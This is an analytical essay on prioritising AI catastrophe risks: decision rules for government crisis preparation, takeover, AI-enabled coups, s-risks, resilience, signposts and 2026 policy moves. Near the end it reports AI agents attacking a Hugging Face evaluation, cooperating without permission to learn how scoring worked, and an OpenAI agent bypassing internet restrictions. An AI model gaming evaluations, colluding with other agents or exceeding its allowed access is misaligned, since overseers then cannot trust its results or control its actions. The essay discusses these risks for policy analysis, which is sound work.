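Some decisions are the same under any sensible rule. Sunstein notes that if a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it without knowing the odds. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether the choice of preparations for an AI crisis might also be the same under several rules. If so, governments could begin preparing before they agree on a rule.

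The 2026 pilot was meant to have eight scenarios for each of four dangers, or 32 in total, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The scenarios for power concentration differ in whether anyone intends the outcome, whether they have the authority to use AI in this way, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

The team defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, they judged whether the government would need it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Five rules turned these ratings into priorities by counting the scenarios in which a capability passed a test:

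| Rule | A capability passes if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

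Most of the rules ranked capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top of almost every list. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off deployed systems passed in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. Coordination seems to help a little in most crises, while cutting off a system helps in fewer crises but can end them.

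A ranking may be the wrong guide for some crises, even if the rule behind it is good. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, and none of those 12 had a substitute. A government that acquired only the top three could still fail completely. The team also judged that governments would find it harder to improvise a response to loss of control or power concentration than to biological threats or cyberattacks.

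Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. Only seven of their scenarios threatened humanity's existence. They also admit that counting scenarios without weights is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting. Mogensen and Thorstad find much the same problem in robust satisficing.

Some agreement between the five rules is also to be expected, because they all reward capabilities that are useful in many scenarios. Any capability that passes the do-no-harm test also passes the no-regret test, and any that passes the worst-case test also passes the load-bearing one. None of the five rules is expected loss, maximin or minimax regret, so the pilot doesn't show that people who disagree about X, Y and Z would agree about what a government should prepare.

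## Which futures should a safety strategy address first?

A future that isn't the worst may still be the one to work on first if it is easier to prevent, if hardly anyone is working on it, or if the chance to prevent it will end sooner.

If a future has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a project that removes a share *r* of the risk reduces the expected loss by *p* × *L* × *r*. Suppose takeover has a 10 per cent chance and would cause a loss of 100. A team that removes 1 per cent of that risk, lowering the chance from 10 to 9.9 per cent, reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Now suppose an s-risk outcome has a 1 per cent chance and would cause a loss of 500. If the same team could remove 4 per cent of that risk, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.01 × 500 × 0.04 = 0.2. The team would therefore do twice as much good by working on the s-risk, even though takeover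 has twice the expected loss.

The share *r* depends on what others already do. Suppose each doubling of total spending on a danger removes another 1 per cent of the risk. An extra $10 million then removes 1 per cent if others spend $10 million, but only about 0.014 per cent if they spend $1 billion. Neglect isn't always a good sign, though, because people may avoid a problem that nobody knows how to make progress on.

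Timing can also change the order. Suppose a team can do one project a year. One project would save 0.15 but is possible only this year, and another would save 0.2 and can wait. If the team starts with the smaller project, it can do both, for a total of 0.35.

*r* is often the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because nobody can observe the catastrophes a project prevented. So people who agree on how bad and how likely each future is can still disagree about which to address first.

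### Takeover first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to prepare for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. They expect human extinction by default if companies soon build AI systems far more capable than people. The halt might have to last decades, because learning to control the goals of such systems might take that long.

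Some advocates of a halt accept that too few people support one today. They would start with an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous projects everywhere if governments decide to. Much of the work would be tracking specialised AI chips. Governments that doubt the danger of takeover might still want an Off Switch because it would also help them deal with terrorists and stolen models.

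Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three other paths: a US government project to build superintelligence before its rivals, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risks of each path as follows:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
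| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they apply to a halt that works. To set priorities, people also need to know how much an extra year of effort would raise the chance of achieving such a halt. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but this difficulty doesn't affect the ratings. They also admit that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and hope that careful design and shared enforcement among countries would reduce this danger.

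The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, raises practical objections to a pause in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A "pause" could mean an end to training larger models, to all AI research, or even to running existing models. If companies had to stop training but could keep selling, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Developers might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspections strict enough to catch them could concentrate power. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured states that already had nuclear weapons. Barak still wants researchers to work on verification so that governments have the option of a verified pause.

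### Power concentration first

In a forum post about *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought describes such coups as "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". One commenter on the coup report argues that this neglect would justify working on coups even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Another replies that this doesn't follow.

If a coup and an AI takeover are equally likely but the coup would be a tenth as bad, work on preventing coups is as valuable only if the same effort removes ten times as large a share of the risk. In the example where each doubling of spending removes 1 per cent of the risk, this would be true if people spent a tenth as much on preventing coups as on preventing AI takeover. If they spent half as much, preventing AI takeover would still come first.

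Timing may be a better argument. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to reinforce itself, because rulers would use their AI systems to secure their position. Rules about whom a military AI system obeys are easier to pass before the army depends on it. The same applies to one remedy in *AI-enabled coups*, having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise them all.

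People could also misuse the warning. A commenter on the coup report imagines leaders putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seizes power will be on their side. Leaders might also race faster against China. Safeguards that depend on officeholders' goodwill are therefore weak, and rules that give courts, legislatures or rival parties a role are safer.

A strategy aimed only at coups would also miss slower changes. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that a small elite could also gain control gradually. She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems and building AI tools that help people understand what is going on.

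### S-risks first

DiGiovanni gives three premises for addressing s-risks first: people today can predictably improve the distant future, preventing intense suffering is among the most important ways to do so, and the best way to prevent that suffering is to avoid the worst cases. The last premise assumes that a few causes account for much of the expected suffering and that the worst futures contain far more suffering than typical ones.

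Very few people work on these causes, and the task may be narrower than making AI safe in general. Developers might need to get an AI system's goals almost exactly right to prevent a takeover, but they might prevent some s-risks just by making sure that it doesn't carry out cruel threats or seek revenge. DiGiovanni therefore recommends research on cooperation between AI systems, which he considers more reliable for this purpose than research on making them share human values.

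The low probability of the worst cases is a serious objection to addressing them first. If the s-risk outcome in the opening example had a 0.1 per cent chance instead of a 1 per cent chance, the team would save 0.02 by working on it, a fifth of what it would save by working on takeover.

People may also be unable to tell which actions help, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that planners don't have to predict centuries of events if they can identify a state of the world that would last, such as rule by an AI system with fixed goals, and make it less likely in the next few decades. This makes the task easier, but planners still have to know which lasting states would lead to more suffering.

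Others argue for preventing extinction first because survivors could think longer about ethics and then deal with s-risks. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if people with humane values remain in control. They might not, for instance, if AI systems took over or if settlers spread so far through space that they could no longer reach agreement. For someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering, the risk of losing everything through extinction may still matter more.

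### Resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a general approach to catastrophic risks. They don't want policy to depend on estimates of AI risk, because they think these lack the kind of evidence that insurers have about accidents. Their main goal is resilience, meaning that society can withstand many kinds of harm, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They propose protecting democratic institutions, building the skills that defences depend on, and other steps that would be useful however AI develops. Some of these measures assume that people stay in control of AI, so they would be of little use after a takeover.

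The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One barrier that stops 90 per cent of attacks would let through 10 per cent, while three independent barriers that each stop 60 per cent would let through 6.4 per cent (0.4³). If the single barrier failed completely, every attack would succeed, but if one of the three did, the other two would still stop 84 per cent.

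In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen reports a finding that supports this view. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a downloadable model to give much more help with making pandemic viruses.

However, some weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against. Barnett and Scher expect this of biological weapons, so they doubt that investing in defence would be enough. Nielsen accepts that solving problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but he fears that AI could advance too suddenly for institutions to keep up. Resilience is also slow to build. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that it requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and that restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society.

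### When one remedy worsens another danger

Barak describes a trade-off between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder and may reduce the risk of takeover, but it gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Wide access spreads power but gives more people dangerous tools.

A strategy should therefore count the harm it adds as well as the harm it prevents. Suppose takeover has a 10 per cent chance and a loss of 100, while a power seizure has a 5 per cent chance and a loss of 80. If putting all advanced AI under one government agency cuts the chance of takeover to 9 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by 1. But if it also raises the chance of a power seizure to 6.5 per cent, it adds 1.2 and does more harm than good. If courts and outside inspectors could limit that rise to 5.5 per cent, the agency would add only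 0.4, for a net reduction of 0.6.

Nielsen's essay explains why distribution can be just as dangerous. He worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, recruited scientists and made sarin gas. An AI system could give a similar group the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. If ten groups each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year. With a thousand such groups, it would be nearly 10 per cent.

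Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that AI confers, whether people or AI systems wield it. He therefore objects to making alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, the main goal. Alignment work also makes AI easier to sell. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT politer and helped it succeed, which brought more money and talent into the AI race. He suspects that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. His argument doesn't show that companies should release systems with worse goals, and he says he isn't arguing for that.

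Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up institutions and defences elsewhere. He prefers the latter, but admits he doesn't see a complete path to success. His approach avoids part of the conflict, because a society can distribute vaccines and the ability to inspect AI companies without distributing the means to make a virus.

Barak would keep restrictions narrow and tied to measurable risks, and otherwise let the public use advanced models under close monitoring. He argues that fear of detection might deter a North Korean agent who would have little reason not to try misusing a model if the only risk were a refusal. He would have AI systems do the monitoring, under strict rules about what they may report, so that no human needs to read people's conversations.

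This depends on his belief that current models fail in ways connected to their task and don't secretly cooperate towards goals of their own. The attack on Hugging Face fits the first part of that belief, since the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. But hundreds of them worked together without permission, which is a reason to be cautious about using similar systems to monitor each other.

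### Harms that make each other worse

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that several harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe even if none would do so alone. He considers harms including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, biological weapons and growing inequality. Some of these would make society worse at dealing with the rest. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals and ministries, as COVID-19 did. Rich people might be too well protected to notice the damage, and disinformation could keep everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong.

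People or AI systems could more easily take over a society in this condition. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power there was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture more of it.

Ranking harms one at a time can put them in the wrong order when one makes another more likely. Suppose a social crisis has a 40 per cent chance and would do 5 units of harm by itself. Takeover would do 100 units, and has a 15 per cent chance if the crisis happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Ranked separately, the crisis has an expected loss of 2 and takeover one of 9. But preventing the crisis would also reduce the expected loss from takeover by 4 (0.4 × 0.1 × 100), so it would save 6 units. A project that halved the chance of the crisis would save 3 units, while one that cut the risk of takeover by a fifth would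 save 1.8.

Harms can also offset each other, since a bad accident might lead to strict rules that prevent something worse. Bales accepts this but focuses on what could go wrong, claiming only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He tentatively suggests giving particular attention to power concentration and to society's ability to reason and cooperate.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of this kind. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack, the US government restricts new models to the AI companies and national security. The restriction looks sensible after an attack, but it helps to start a secret race, and China begins a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes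 it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

### Measures that help in several futures

Some measures would be useful whichever danger comes first:

| Measure | What it could help prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for hidden goals and loyalties | Takeover, coups | A capable model may recognise the test |
| Giving courts, legislatures and journalists strong AI systems | Coups, gradual disempowerment | They may come to depend on the suppliers |
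| Screening DNA orders and detecting new viruses early | Misuse, takeover with biological weapons | Attackers may find a different weapon |
| Buying government AI from several suppliers | Coups, large accidents | The models may share a flaw |
| Research on cooperation between AI systems | S-risks, war | Its results may not apply to later systems |

In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues add technical expertise within government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They also warn that almost any safety spending can look justified if its supporters only have to mention a catastrophe. Money spent on unlikely futures can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large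 companies over new ones.

A measure can be useful in many futures without being sufficient in any of them. In the planning pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the most demanding loss-of-control scenario required nearly every capability the team had rated. It might therefore make sense for planners to fund the widely useful measures first, then add at least one aimed at the danger they fear most.

### Signposts

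Planners can put off some decisions until they know more and agree in advance on signposts, which are observable events they will treat as reasons to revise the plan. Sarma and colleagues call these triggers and give two examples: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against plans that assume slow progress.

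Different policies need different signposts. Security measures should take effect when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, because acting after its release would be too late. Help for workers can begin once jobs are lost, but governments have to set up the benefits and retraining schemes years earlier.

A signpost is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that the longest tasks it could complete half the time would take a person at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that this task length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model would complete three-week tasks (120 hours of full-time work) half the time by about early 2027. A government that needed two years to train inspectors would have to start before it saw that signpost.

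The RAND team warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones without causing dramatic changes in policy, and people disagree about what each milestone means. In a table from early 2026, the team described models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

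But officials can easily explain away a signpost if it commits nobody to anything. They could commit in advance to a public review within a month of seeing a signpost, and require anyone who wants to keep the old plan to defend it. Sarma and colleagues don't propose this, but it would preserve the flexibility they want.

The RAND study's indicators cover reasoning, automated research, economic effects, spending on computing power, and abilities relevant to national security, but not who controls the systems. Planners worried about a coup might also track how far a developer's internal models are ahead of those available to outsiders, and how many military units could operate without the consent of human soldiers. Language models drafted most of the study under human direction and review, which is another reason to treat its list as a starting point.

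### What developers and governments did in 2026

By early October 2026, the leading developers had taken some steps against takeover, but these fell far short of a verified halt. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Evaluators with enough access could look for signs of a coup as well as for models with dangerous goals. Coordinating the pace is harder, because a company that keeps to the agreement loses if the others don't.

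OpenAI also paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). That shows a company can stop when it sees a specific danger. But OpenAI decides for itself when to resume, and such policies can change. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

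The White House accord could help against several dangers if companies keep to it, but it is not legally enforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, September 2026). In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). If that office became the main overseer of AI companies, it might respond quickly to a dangerous system. Courts and Congress would then need their own access to the auditors' findings to guard against misuse by the president.
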